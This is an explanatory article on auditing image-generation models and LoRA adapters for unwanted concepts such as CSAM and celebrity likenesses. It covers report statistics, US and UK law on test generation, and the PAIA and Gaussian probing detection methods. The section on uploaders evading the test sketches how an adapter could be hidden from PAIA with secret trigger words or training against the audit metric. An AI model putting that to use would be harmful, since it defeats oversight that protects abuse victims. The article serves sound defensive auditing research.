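People also check the classifier, but checking only the flagged images measures its precision and not its recall. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 10,000 images and a reviewer confirms 40 of those flags, so precision is 80%. The reviewer then checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged images and finds none that show the concept. By the formula for clean samples, up to 0.99% of the 9,950 unflagged images could still show it. In that worst case, the classifier missed about 99 images and its recall is only 29%. If the reviewer checks 3,000 unflagged images and all are clean, the worst case is about 10 missed images and a recall of 80%. Checking 3,000 images at five seconds each takes a little over four hours.

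### When reviewers disagree

All of this treats the reviewer as correct. To check how far this holds, an auditor can have two people independently label the same images, 200 in this invented example.

| Invented counts | Second reviewer: unsafe | Second reviewer: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer: safe | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

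They agree on 180 images, or 90%, which sounds good. But each calls 90% of the images safe, so they would often agree even if they were labelling at random. The expected agreement by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers disagree mainly about the images that matter. They agreed on only 10 of the 30 images that at least one of them called unsafe.

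Such disagreement limits what we can conclude from any classifier's score. If the first reviewer's labels were treated as the truth, the second reviewer would score 50% recall and 50% precision, although both may have been equally careful. A classifier's low score on borderline material may therefore reflect an unclear definition as much as a bad classifier.

Two reviewers can settle disputed cases by discussion, as they did for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. This gives each image a single agreed label, which is convenient for scoring classifiers. However, one reviewer may have given way to the other, so an auditor should also keep the labels from before the discussion. A more specific definition would probably help human reviewers too, as a list of conditions helped GPT-5.4 in the test by Zhu and colleagues.

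### The cost of looking

Kale and colleagues cite research linking exposure to CSAM with trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder, and they also count the demands of adversarial testing as a risk. Unlike a moderator, who sees what other people have uploaded, a tester has to think of ways to obtain the image and then look at it. Zewe notes in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that doing this repeatedly can harm evaluators.

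Organisations can reduce how much reviewers see by blurring each image until the reviewer chooses to reveal it. Das, Dang and Lease tested interactive blurring in a 2020 paper, cited by Kale and colleagues, and found that it helps moderators reduce their exposure. Blurring probably helps less when the decision depends on a small detail, such as a face that looks a little too young.

Another way is hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each file and compares it with those of known abuse images, so that nobody has to judge the same picture again. UK border officers can scan a traveller's phone this way, and according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the officer gets an alert without seeing the picture. Other organisations have people check the matches, as Amazon does for its photo-storage service.

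Hash matching is of little use in auditing an image model because a newly generated picture isn't on any list of known images. A hosting site can instead keep a list of hashes of known harmful models and block those files, but a small change to a file defeats an ordinary hash. Building such a list can mean visiting dark-web sites dedicated to child abuse, which Kale and colleagues describe as a serious risk to the researcher, both legally and for their wellbeing.

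### What the report counts measure

The most quoted figures on AI and CSAM come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the US hotline for suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports were not about AI-generated CSAM, although Zewe describes them that way.

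About 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports came from Amazon AI Services. NCMEC explains that they concerned suspected CSAM that Amazon had detected in its AI training data. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed roughly the first 380,000, from the first half of 2025. Amazon had found these by matching hashes against a database of known images of real victims, and it stated that none of its reports were of AI-generated material. The reports were of little use to investigators. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make them actionable.

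The misreading is common even among specialists. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for the first half of 2025, and most of those must have come from Amazon.

Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025, roughly six times the total for 2024. This comparison is uncertain because Amazon set up its reporting channel in 2024, and some of its reports may be in that year's total. The remaining reports also vary widely. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, they include chats and other activity in which generative AI played some part, as well as images that NCMEC staff judged to be AI-generated. More than 12,000 concerned CSAM that companies found in training data. Just over 7,000, about 0.5% of the headline figure, concerned users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM, the category most relevant to an auditor of image models. Some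 of the other reports may also involve generated images.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, counts images and videos that its analysts have assessed. The UK government factsheet puts its total for 2024 and 2025 at more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies it found 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65% of the 2025 videos in Category A, the most severe. The IWF reports that it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

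These figures are much smaller than NCMEC's but easier to interpret, because a person has looked at each item. They still depend on where the analysts search, so they don't measure how much material exists. In a finding directly relevant to adapters, IWF analysts came across a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse.

### The law in the United States

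Anyone who generates CSAM to test a model in the United States risks prosecution. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly produce an obscene picture of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the minor exists. It also covers attempts, so a tester whose prompt returns a harmless picture could still have committed an offence. Kale and colleagues likewise treat prompting for such images as illegal in itself. They report that some developers test harmless substitutes instead, while others avoid this kind of testing.

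In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit appeals court considered part of Section 1466A in *United States v. Anderegg*. Prosecutors alleged that a software engineer had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children and had sent such material to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed the dismissal and lost.

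Three Supreme Court decisions determined the result. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects possession of obscene material in the home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) lets the government ban possession even there if the material shows real children. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) rejected arguments for treating images of virtual children the same way. The government conceded that the images in the case showed no actual child, so *Stanley* applied. The Seventh Circuit judges had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw", now that generated images can look real, but they could not overrule the Supreme Court.

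The ruling gives testers very little protection, because it concerns keeping images at home, and an auditor has to produce them, usually on an organisation's computers. The production charge still stands. If an adapter reproduces a real victim, as the adapters on the page found by the IWF do, the images may fall under *Osborne* instead. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. A clarification that narrowed the *Stanley* exception would not help testers either, because it would make the law stricter.

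A good motive is not an obvious defence to an obscenity charge. Under the Supreme Court's test, material is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The test concerns the work as a whole, not the reason for making it, so a tester's argument that the images have scientific value might fail. Few organisations would want to risk prosecution by relying on that argument.

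Kale and colleagues summarise who may do what, mainly under US law.

| | Access CSAM | Train on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers and hosting platforms | Only in limited cases | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hotlines know the material best but are not legally allowed to test a model for it. The police are allowed to, but they may lack the budget or technical skill.

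### Safety methods that presuppose access

Kale and colleagues argue that this is a problem for AI safety research as a whole. Standard methods require researchers to collect examples of the harm, get the model to produce it and measure whether a fix has worked. For CSAM, almost no one can legally do any of this. Training a classifier requires examples of what it should catch. Many techniques for making a model resist harmful retraining require researchers to train it on the harmful task first. Existing techniques for checking whether a model was trained on abuse images rely on prompting it to reproduce them.

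Keeping CSAM out of the training data may not prevent a model from generating it, because a model can combine concepts that it learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on separate pictures of people with blond hair and people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blond people wearing glasses, although the training data contained no such picture. A model might similarly combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Kale and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cretu and colleagues, who used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Cretu and colleagues removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data, and a model could still generate children wearing glasses.

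These experiments show that filtering doesn't guarantee safety, but also the weakness of stand-ins. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and a model may combine them with other features more or less easily than it combines the concepts that matter. Researchers can't check how well the result holds for those concepts without generating the illegal images. The same doubt applies to Africa and colleagues' use of apparent age as a benign proxy for training their weight-based detector.

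The paper considers the objection that child safety needs only more consistent use of existing methods. The objection is partly right, since developers can filter training data and platforms can remove "nudifying" services that a simple text search would find, both without a research breakthrough. Thorn also makes detection software, so it has an interest in technical solutions. But developers who cannot test for a capability cannot tell whether a safeguard has removed it, and using existing methods more consistently doesn't solve that problem.

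A more serious objection is that changing the law could remove the need for new methods, because if vetted organisations could lawfully test models, much of the difficulty would disappear for the models they tested. Kale and colleagues reply that legal and technical solutions have to develop together. They ask policymakers to let vetted institutions carry out secure, limited testing, which suggests that US law did not adequately allow it when they wrote.

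### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has begun to create one. AI-generated CSAM is already illegal to make, possess or distribute there. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the government acknowledged that companies therefore could not test their models for it, or faced significant legal risk if they tried, and could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

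The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The purpose of the testing can be to investigate whether a technology "may have been made or adapted" to create prohibited material, which is close to what this field calls specialisation, or to test whether someone could use it to create such material, which is capability. An authorisation could therefore cover an adapter trained on abuse images as well as a general model that nobody intended to produce them.

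Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects testers only once Parliament has approved regulations and the Secretary of State has then authorised them to test. No such regulations appear to have been made by early December 2026. Until they are, a British company that generates CSAM to test its model is in much the same legal position as before the Act.

Section 111 doesn't require developers to submit a model for testing or give testers a right to demand one. Some early coverage gave a different impression. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) described new obligations for developers, and Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* appeared when the government had only proposed an amendment.

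The Act does not specify who will qualify for authorisation. The UK government memorandum refers to organisations with a legitimate need to test, and to officials in the Home Office or other departments. MLex names the IWF as a possible tester, and Greenberg reports that both child-safety charities and technology firms could apply the new rules. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on individual authorisations. The government says this is because the list of testers may have to change quickly.

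The conditions for authorised testing have also not been set yet. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let the Secretary of State suspend or withdraw it, provide for fees, and make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The Act doesn't specify where testers must work, when they must delete the images or who may see them. These details will largely determine whether the arrangement is safe, and the UK government mentions the risk that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions.

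The defence could cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent, as well as CSAM. The November 2025 amendment added these categories to the bill, an earlier version of which provided only for testing child sexual abuse image generators. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that this would allow testing for a wider range of harms, and that the provisions apply throughout the UK.

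The Act also affects audits that generate no images. Section 72 creates an offence, for England and Wales, of making, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Equivalent sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The definition includes "information in electronic form", so it would cover a LoRA adapter trained on abuse images. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. Once it is, a researcher who collects such adapters to train a detector will need a defence even if they generate no images. The Act provides one for work done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the researcher would have to prove it. Regulations under section 111 could give an authorised researcher firmer protection.

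### What authorised testing could achieve

The best argument for authorised testing is that it would produce direct evidence. One illegal image from a model would prove that the model can make them, and a developer could try the same prompts again after adding a safeguard. Testers could also check whether tests with harmless stand-ins predict the results of the real tests. If they do, organisations without authorisation could rely on the stand-ins with more confidence.

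Every successful test of a model's outputs creates new abuse material, and an adapter trained on images of a real victim would produce new images of her. Someone may have to look at them. Software could classify the images and delete them unseen, but then the audit would depend on a classifier whose errors no person had checked. Even if a series of prompts produced no abuse material, that would not prove the model is safe.

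A small group of authorised testers also couldn't generate and review images for every adapter that users upload. It makes more sense for them to test major base models and adapters that other evidence has made suspicious, and to check the methods that everyone else has to use. One of those methods is Gaussian probing, which Suriyakumar and colleagues developed with Thorn in response to the legal ban. It feeds random numbers into a model and records the activations without producing an image.

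## Denoising error as a test for a named concept

When the unwanted concept is a person or a character, an auditor can usually lawfully obtain pictures of it to test the model. The auditor adds noise to each picture and measures how well the model predicts that noise. An adapter trained on a singer's photographs should improve the predictions for other photographs of her. Yuan and colleagues turned this idea into a method, Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA). It needs the adapter, its base model and about ten reference pictures of the concept, and it generates no images.

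### Comparing the adapted model with its base model

One model's denoising error means little by itself. It depends on how much noise the auditor added and on the picture, since a plain studio portrait is easier to denoise than a crowd scene. PAIA therefore gives the same noised picture to the adapted model and to the base model, and subtracts one error from the other:

Cₜ = average of ( ‖ε − ε̂′(zₜ, p)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, p)‖² )

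Here zₜ is the latent of a reference picture noised to step t, p is a prompt, and ε is the noise the auditor added. The adapted model predicts ε̂′ and the base model predicts ε̂. The average is over the reference pictures. Yuan and colleagues call Cₜ the calibrated error, and it is negative when the adapter has improved the predictions.

The invented numbers below show the calculation for an adapter trained on a singer.

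| Invented errors | Base model | With the adapter | Calibrated error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the singer | 0.050 | 0.042 | −0.008 | −16% |
| Pictures of an unrelated concept | 0.050 | 0.051 | +0.001 | +2% |

The error on the unrelated pictures rises slightly because training on one person pulls the model away from the broad range of images it originally learned. With a threshold of −0.004, the auditor would conclude that the adapter has learned the singer but not the other concept. The percentages in the last column are useful for comparing steps, because the base model's error varies a lot with the amount of noise.

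### Early steps, late steps and the prompt

Generation starts at step 1,000 and counts down, so the early steps have large values of t and very noisy latents. Yuan and colleagues measured the calibrated error at each stage and found that it best separates a learned concept from unrelated ones in the early steps. Diffusion models set a picture's overall structure early and add texture later, and who or what the picture shows usually depends more on structure than on texture.

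Unfortunately, the prompt also matters most in the early steps, and the auditor may not know the right one. To see why its influence fades, consider one location in the latent and the proportions in which it draws on each token of the prompt. If S is the list of these proportions, a small change in the scores that match the location to the tokens changes the proportions in line with

diag(S) − SSᵀ

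where diag(S) is a square table with the proportions on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If a location draws equally on two tokens, the entries of this table are 0.25 or −0.25. If it draws 99% on one token and 1% on the other, they shrink to about 0.01 in size, so the same change to the scores has roughly a twenty-fifth of the effect.

Yuan and colleagues measured both quantities in their adapted models. Late in generation, nearly all the attention went to the marker that opens every prompt, and diag(S) − SSᵀ fell towards zero. These measurements are the main evidence, because the accompanying theorem only proves that the prompt's influence has an upper limit. A prompt can also affect the picture by changing what each token contributes, which this table doesn't capture. But the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 processes tokens from left to right, so the opening marker has the same vector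 whatever words follow it, and a location that attends almost entirely to the marker gets almost no information from those words.

So the early steps are informative but need a good prompt, while the late steps can do without one but are less informative. PAIA deals with this by changing which parts of the adapter it switches on:

- for t > 500, all of the adapter's changes except those to the cross-attention layers
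- for t ≤ 500, all of the adapter's changes

Yuan and colleagues call the result the conditional calibrated error. In the early half, both models' cross-attention layers still process the prompt, but with the base model's weights. A bad prompt then worsens both predictions in much the same way, so most of its effect should cancel in the subtraction.

The auditor still has to supply a prompt, and PAIA uses a software-generated caption for each reference picture. Captions worked almost as well as the prompts used in training. An empty prompt, or five stock phrases such as "best quality" and "natural lighting", did only slightly worse. Switching off the early cross-attention changes improved the results in most but not all comparisons, so it seems to be a refinement rather than the main reason the method works.

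The refinement is less useful for adapters that change only the cross-attention layers. For these adapters, the model that PAIA tests in the early half is identical to the base model, so the conditional calibrated error there is exactly zero and all the evidence has to come from the less informative late half. The study's adapters also changed the self-attention layers, so the study does not show how much this would reduce accuracy. The refinement also cannot be applied directly to FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layers to switch off. An auditor could still compute the plain calibrated error on a FLUX adapter, but the study tested only adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

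### Deciding which errors are unusual

The threshold of −0.004 in the example was arbitrary. To set one properly, an auditor would need many pictures that the adapter can generate and many that it can't, but uploaders often post fewer than ten sample images. PAIA instead learns the typical errors for pictures unrelated to the adapter, and checks whether the errors for the reference pictures are unusual by comparison.

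The auditor collects 100 to 200 unrelated pictures and computes the conditional calibrated error of each at several steps. The Isolation Forest algorithm then divides these pictures into groups by cutting at random error values, and repeats this many times. Pictures with errors at the edge of the usual range end up alone in a group after fewer cuts than pictures with errors in the middle. The auditor then applies the same cuts to the reference pictures. If they end up alone after unusually few cuts, PAIA classifies the adapter as having learned the concept.

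This design has two consequences that Yuan and colleagues don't discuss. Isolation Forest makes its cuts within the range of the unrelated pictures, so a reference picture just outside that range can score about the same as one far outside it. A small improvement on everything from one film may therefore look much like a large improvement on one character. The program also responds to unusually high errors, which would mean the adapter had made the model worse at the concept, so an auditor should check whether the error rose or fell before acting on a flag.

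The choice of program matters a great deal. Yuan and colleagues tried five on the same errors.

| Outlier detector | Accuracy on celebrities | Accuracy on cartoon characters |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 92% | 92% |
| Angle-based detection | 90% | 88% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 89% | 89% |
| One-class SVM | 64% | 73% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 53% | 57% |

The two weakest detectors caught every learned concept but also flagged most of the unrelated ones. Choosing the best of the five detectors on the test data slightly overstates its performance. Still, three quite different detectors scored within three or four points of one another, which suggests that the denoising errors contain a real signal.

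The number of unrelated pictures matters less, and accuracy stopped improving at about 120. In the tests, these pictures came from the same category as the concept, so the program compared a celebrity with other celebrities. This makes the test harder and more convincing, because an adapter that improved all portraits would lower the errors on the unrelated pictures too.

### Results on adapters with known training data

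Yuan and colleagues first tested PAIA on the celebrity and cartoon adapters they had trained for their comparison with prompt-based methods. It reached 92% accuracy on the celebrities, with 90% precision and 94% recall. These percentages fit three missed celebrities out of 50 and five false alarms in 50 tests on the wrong person. The best of the six prompt-based baselines reached 75% accuracy. With only 100 tests, PAIA's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 96%, which is still well above the baseline's score.

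PAIA also reached 92% accuracy on the cartoon characters, compared with 79% for the best baseline. The 92% comes from Yuan and colleagues' table, while their text gives 91%. This discrepancy matters less than the fact that the test had only ten characters. Cartoon characters also tend to have a distinctive drawing style, so PAIA may partly be detecting the style of the show.

PAIA remained accurate when an adapter had learned two or three concepts instead of one, although accuracy dropped slightly for adapters trained on two celebrities. It also remained accurate when the adapter's trigger word was unrelated to the concept, as expected, since PAIA never uses the trigger word. With these adapters, it detected all 50 celebrities and reached 94% accuracy, while its results on cartoon characters stayed the same. The improvement on celebrities comes from detecting three more people, so it may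 be chance, or it may reflect the stronger memorisation that Yuan and colleagues suspect in such adapters.

### Results on adapters from Civitai

The larger test used 690 adapters that other people had trained and shared on Civitai. Yuan and colleagues searched the site by tag and took the most downloaded adapters in four categories. They tested each adapter with ten pictures of its concept and ten of something unrelated. The published percentages correspond exactly to one decision per set of ten, so readers can calculate the number of errors from them.

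| Category | Adapters | Accuracy | Concepts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 94.0% | 12 | 9 |
| Cartoons | 145 | 96.9% | 5 | 4 |
| Video games | 192 | 95.8% | 5 | 11 |
| Films | 179 | 92.7% | 11 | 15 |

Overall, PAIA detected 95.2% of the concepts and gave false positives in 5.7% of the tests on unrelated pictures. This is the best evidence for the method because people outside the research team trained these adapters with their own pictures and settings, so the result can't be due to a peculiarity of the researchers' own training.

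The choice of adapters probably improved these results, however. Popular adapters are likely to be well trained, and a clumsy or obscure one might produce a weaker signal. Yuan and colleagues also removed duplicates and all adapters that teach a style instead of a subject, so the results are little evidence that PAIA could detect an adapter that copies an illustrator's style. Style may be harder to detect because much of it lies in texture, which the model adds in the late denoising steps, where PAIA separates concepts less well.

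The source of the matching pictures could matter too. Yuan and colleagues describe them only as images associated with the concept. If they were sample images posted with the adapters, the adapters had probably generated many of them, and an adapter should denoise its own output especially well. Detection would then be harder for a moderator working from ten press photographs of a singer.

A large share of the mistakes involved closely related concepts, such as two characters from *Star Wars* or two subjects by the same creator. An adapter trained on one character also learns the film's costumes, sets and lighting, which lowers its error on pictures of the other characters. This confusion may not matter much to a studio that owns the whole film, but it matters more to an auditor who needs to know which of two actors in the same series an adapter depicts. The auditor could use pictures of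 the other actor in similar scenes as the unrelated set, although the study didn't test this.

### Checking one name or a thousand

A false alarm rate of 5.7% is tolerable when a moderator is checking one complaint, but it becomes a serious problem when a site checks each new adapter against a long list of names. With 1,000 names, the rate implies about 57 false alarms per adapter. If the adapter does depict one person on the list, only about one flag in 58 is correct.

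A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but Yuan and colleagues report results at only one setting, so we can't tell how many real matches it would miss. Qiu and colleagues similarly criticize tests like PAIA for covering only concepts specified in advance, which means repeating the test for each candidate when the concept is unknown. Testing more concepts leaves fewer gaps but produces more false alarms.

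The time per name also depends on how many names the site checks on each adapter. On a celebrity adapter, PAIA took 483 seconds to check the first name and 54 seconds for each further name. Most of the 483 seconds goes on measuring denoising errors for the unrelated pictures, and the auditor can reuse those errors for every name tested on the same adapter. Checking 1,000 names would take about 15 hours, compared with more than 13 days for PEZ, the most accurate baseline on celebrities.

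The abstract's claim that PAIA is 18 to 40 times faster is based on the 54-second figure. When the auditor checks one name, PAIA is only about two to four times faster than the methods that search for prompts, and about six times slower than generating images from captions, which is less accurate.

Suppose instead that a film studio wants a site to search every adapter for one character. The errors on the unrelated pictures depend on the adapter, so the site has to compute them again for each one. At 483 seconds each, checking the 100,200 Civitai adapters whose records Yuan and colleagues collected would take about a year and a half on the same hardware. Storing the base model's errors, which are the same for every adapter to that model, could cut this time by up to about half, and the site could spread the work over many machines. But the method is better suited to investigating a suspicious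 adapter than to searching a whole site.

The site could also use PAIA to shorten the list and then generate images for the remaining names. Running PEZ on 58 names would take about 19 hours, and a person could look at the results. This works only for concepts the site may lawfully generate.

### Whether a lower error proves that the model can generate the concept

A model that gets better at removing noise from pictures of a concept should usually be able to generate that concept too, although the two abilities are different. Generation consists only of repeated noise predictions, so if a model's predictions were as good as possible at every step, for every picture of the singer and the right prompt, it would produce pictures of her from pure noise.

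But PAIA starts from real pictures of the singer. On the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues used, a picture at step 100 still has a weight of about 0.95, so her face is plainly visible and the model only has to remove a little noise. A model could do that well but be bad at producing her face from pure noise, which it has to do when a user generates an image. The early steps of generation are a better test because noise hides most of the picture, which is another reason not to rely on the late steps alone.

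A calibrated error also shows only relative improvement. A fall from 0.050 to 0.042 doesn't show that the error is low enough for the model to produce a recognisable likeness. The error is also an average over the whole latent, and the face may take up a small part of it. An adapter trained on other people photographed on the same stage could therefore lower the error by denoising the lights and microphone better. Comparing with unrelated pictures guards against this only if those pictures share the same setting.

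Research on concept erasure gives another reason to separate whether a model retains a concept from whether it generates it on request. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which changing a model's weights can stop it from depicting a concept. The change may interfere with the process that guides generation towards the concept, or it may make the concept itself less likely. If only the guidance is broken, the model might still denoise pictures of the concept well while failing to draw it on request. A low error would then show that the model retains some information about the concept, but it would be a poor guide to the images users get.

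Yuan and colleagues' scoring of PAIA supports the same conclusion. In the controlled test, they counted an adapter as a positive case because they had trained it on the concept, and they did not need to confirm that it could draw the person. The 92% accuracy therefore measures how well PAIA detects what an adapter was trained on, so it supports claims about specialisation much better than claims about capability.

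A negative result is even weaker evidence about capability, because the base model may already be able to generate the concept without the adapter. To test capability, the auditor should follow a positive result by generating images, provided the concept is lawful to generate.

### Uploaders who try to evade the test

Yuan and colleagues limit their claims to uploaders who aren't trying to defeat the audit, and argue that these uploaders account for most of what people share. They treat the unrelated trigger words as a simple check on robustness, but those adapters were otherwise trained normally, so the check doesn't show how PAIA would perform on an adapter optimised to evade it.

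An uploader might be able to evade PAIA by confining the adapter's changes to the cross-attention layers and training it to behave like the base model unless the prompt contains a secret word. PAIA ignores those changes in the early half of generation and would run the adapter without the secret word in the late half, so both halves might look normal. An uploader could also compute the calibrated error during training and penalise any fall, since the formula and the base model are both public.

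Yuan and colleagues tested neither approach, and each might make the adapter worse at generating the concept. They expect that inspecting each model would take longer with stronger defences, which would reduce the method's speed advantage.

### Concepts without reference pictures

Someone who complains about an adapter can usually supply the reference pictures. Even a private individual can provide ten photographs of herself more easily than a moderator could find them.

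Almost no one can use PAIA to test for CSAM, because the test requires abuse images. Reporting hotlines may be an exception, since in the United States they are allowed to hold such images but not to generate them, and PAIA generates none. A hotline could perhaps use it to check whether an adapter had learned from images of a known victim. Ordinary photographs of the child might also reveal that the adapter depicts her, but they could not show that it depicts abuse.

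Investigators have asked for methods without this requirement. In the ESGI research brief *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, the company CameraForensics asked mathematicians to infer what kinds of images dominated an adapter's training without knowing its prompts or anything about how it was trained. The brief listed PAIA's image-free approach as one possible starting point. Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) responded, under the same title, with a framework that combines several kinds of evidence, including a model's weights and the path its latents take during denoising. They left controlled experiments to future work, so the framework has no error rate yet to compare with PAIA's.

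## Internal activations in response to random noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed Gaussian probing for auditors who are not allowed to generate or possess abuse images. The auditor runs a model on random noise and records the model's activations. The method needs no reference pictures, but it does need a set of adapters whose training is already known. Kale and colleagues list automatic assessment of models among 15 open problems and ask for auditing methods that need no images. Three Thorn researchers worked on both papers.

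### From noise to one list of numbers

For each adapter, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Load the adapter into its base model.
2. Draw a latent of pure random noise and leave the prompt empty.
3. Run 30 denoising steps with a sampler that adds no fresh noise.
4. At every step, record the activations of one or more chosen layers.
5. Average the recordings over the steps, repeat from other random starts, and average over those too.
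6. Give the resulting list of numbers to a classifier trained on adapters with known labels.

The auditor never runs the decoder, so no picture appears.

Write Δ for the adapter's weight changes, ν for one random start and H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν) for the activations at step t. The average over T steps is

H̄(Δ; ν) = (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν)

and the average over m random starts is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ H̄(Δ; νⱼ)

Each random start is called a "probe". Φ(Δ) estimates the average response over all possible noise, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of probes, m, so quadrupling m halves the error. Every adapter gets the same probes, so two adapters can't look different just because they received different noise. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish averages over one set of probes from averages over another. The classifiers failed, so the choice of probes seems to matter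 little.

The final classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in Φ(Δ) by a learned weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the highest total.

Testing one adapter with 1,024 probes and 30 steps per probe takes 30,720 passes through the network, about as much denoising as generating 1,000 images without guidance. The method avoids writing prompts and reviewing images but saves little computation.

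### Why the average should depend on what the adapter learned

If the adapter's changes are small, their effect on the activations is approximately linear:

H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν) − H⁽ᵗ⁾(0; ν) ≈ Jₜ · vec(Δ)

H⁽ᵗ⁾(0; ν) is the base model's response to the same noise, and vec(Δ) is the adapter's weight changes written as one long list. The Jacobian Jₜ is a table of how much each activation changes when each weight changes slightly.

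In a toy model with two weights, one activation and J = (3, 0), an adapter that changes the weights by 0.1 and 0.5 moves the activation by 3 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.3. The change to the second weight is five times larger than the change to the first but has no effect on the activation. A classifier that reads the weights would have to learn to ignore this change, which does not appear in the activation.

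The base model's response is the same for all its adapters, so the classifier's constant term can account for it and the auditor doesn't have to subtract it. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that low rank confines each adapter's effect to a few directions, which is some reason to expect a linear classifier to be enough. However, different adapters can use different directions, so low rank doesn't guarantee that a linear boundary will separate harmful adapters from harmless ones. The researchers treat whether such a boundary exists as a question for experiments.

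Averaging also discards information, as these invented activations show.

| Invented activations | Start A | Start B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| With a beach adapter | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| With a forest adapter | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The forest adapter changes the activation on both starts but leaves the average unchanged. A real layer has many activations, and an adapter's changes are unlikely to cancel out on all of them by accident, though someone might be able to train an adapter so that they do.

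### Adapters trained for the experiment

To test the method under controlled conditions, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adapters on safe pictures and 1,000 on adult sexual content, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. The safe pictures came from seven collections, including Flickr photographs and WikiArt paintings, and the sexual content came from three, including Danbooru2023, a collection of anime-style drawings. Before training, the researchers removed anything that Thorn's software flagged as possible CSAM.

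The adapters were trained with randomly chosen settings, including ranks from 4 to 256 and between one and 1,000 training pictures. Otherwise, if adult adapters usually had a high rank, for instance, a classifier might learn to recognize the rank instead of the content.

For comparison, they trained classifiers on the weights themselves. A large adapter has too many weights to use directly, so they used random projection, multiplying each layer's weights by a random matrix to compress them to 256 numbers. In ordinary cross-validation, where the classifier trains on four fifths of the adapters and is tested on the remaining fifth, both methods separated safe from adult adapters almost perfectly.

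That result is better evidence of specialisation than of capability. The researchers picked the number of training steps from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so about a quarter of the adapters probably had only one step, hardly enough to learn to draw anything. The classifier was nearly perfect, so it must have recognised most of those too. It detected the traces that training pictures leave in an adapter, whether or not the adapter works.

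A harder test held out one whole safe collection and one whole adult collection, so the classifier had to label adapters trained on unfamiliar sources. Gaussian probing did better than the projected weights on SDXL but worse on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. FLUX was the most common base among the adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed.

### Recognising the content or the collection

Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that the weights' better scores are misleading. Besides sharing a subject, pictures in one collection may have similar resolution, cropping, compression and colours, and an adapter trained on them could learn these features too. A classifier that relied on them would do well in the experiment but badly on adapters trained on other people's pictures.

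A classifier trained to tell which of two collections an adapter came from can show what each method picks up. A method that responds only to sexual content should succeed when one collection is safe and the other adult, and fail when both are safe or both are adult. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing came close to this pattern, scoring near chance within each class and high across classes. Classifiers using the projected weights could tell almost any two collections apart. On SDXL, Gaussian probing also seemed to respond to both the content and the collection an adapter came from.

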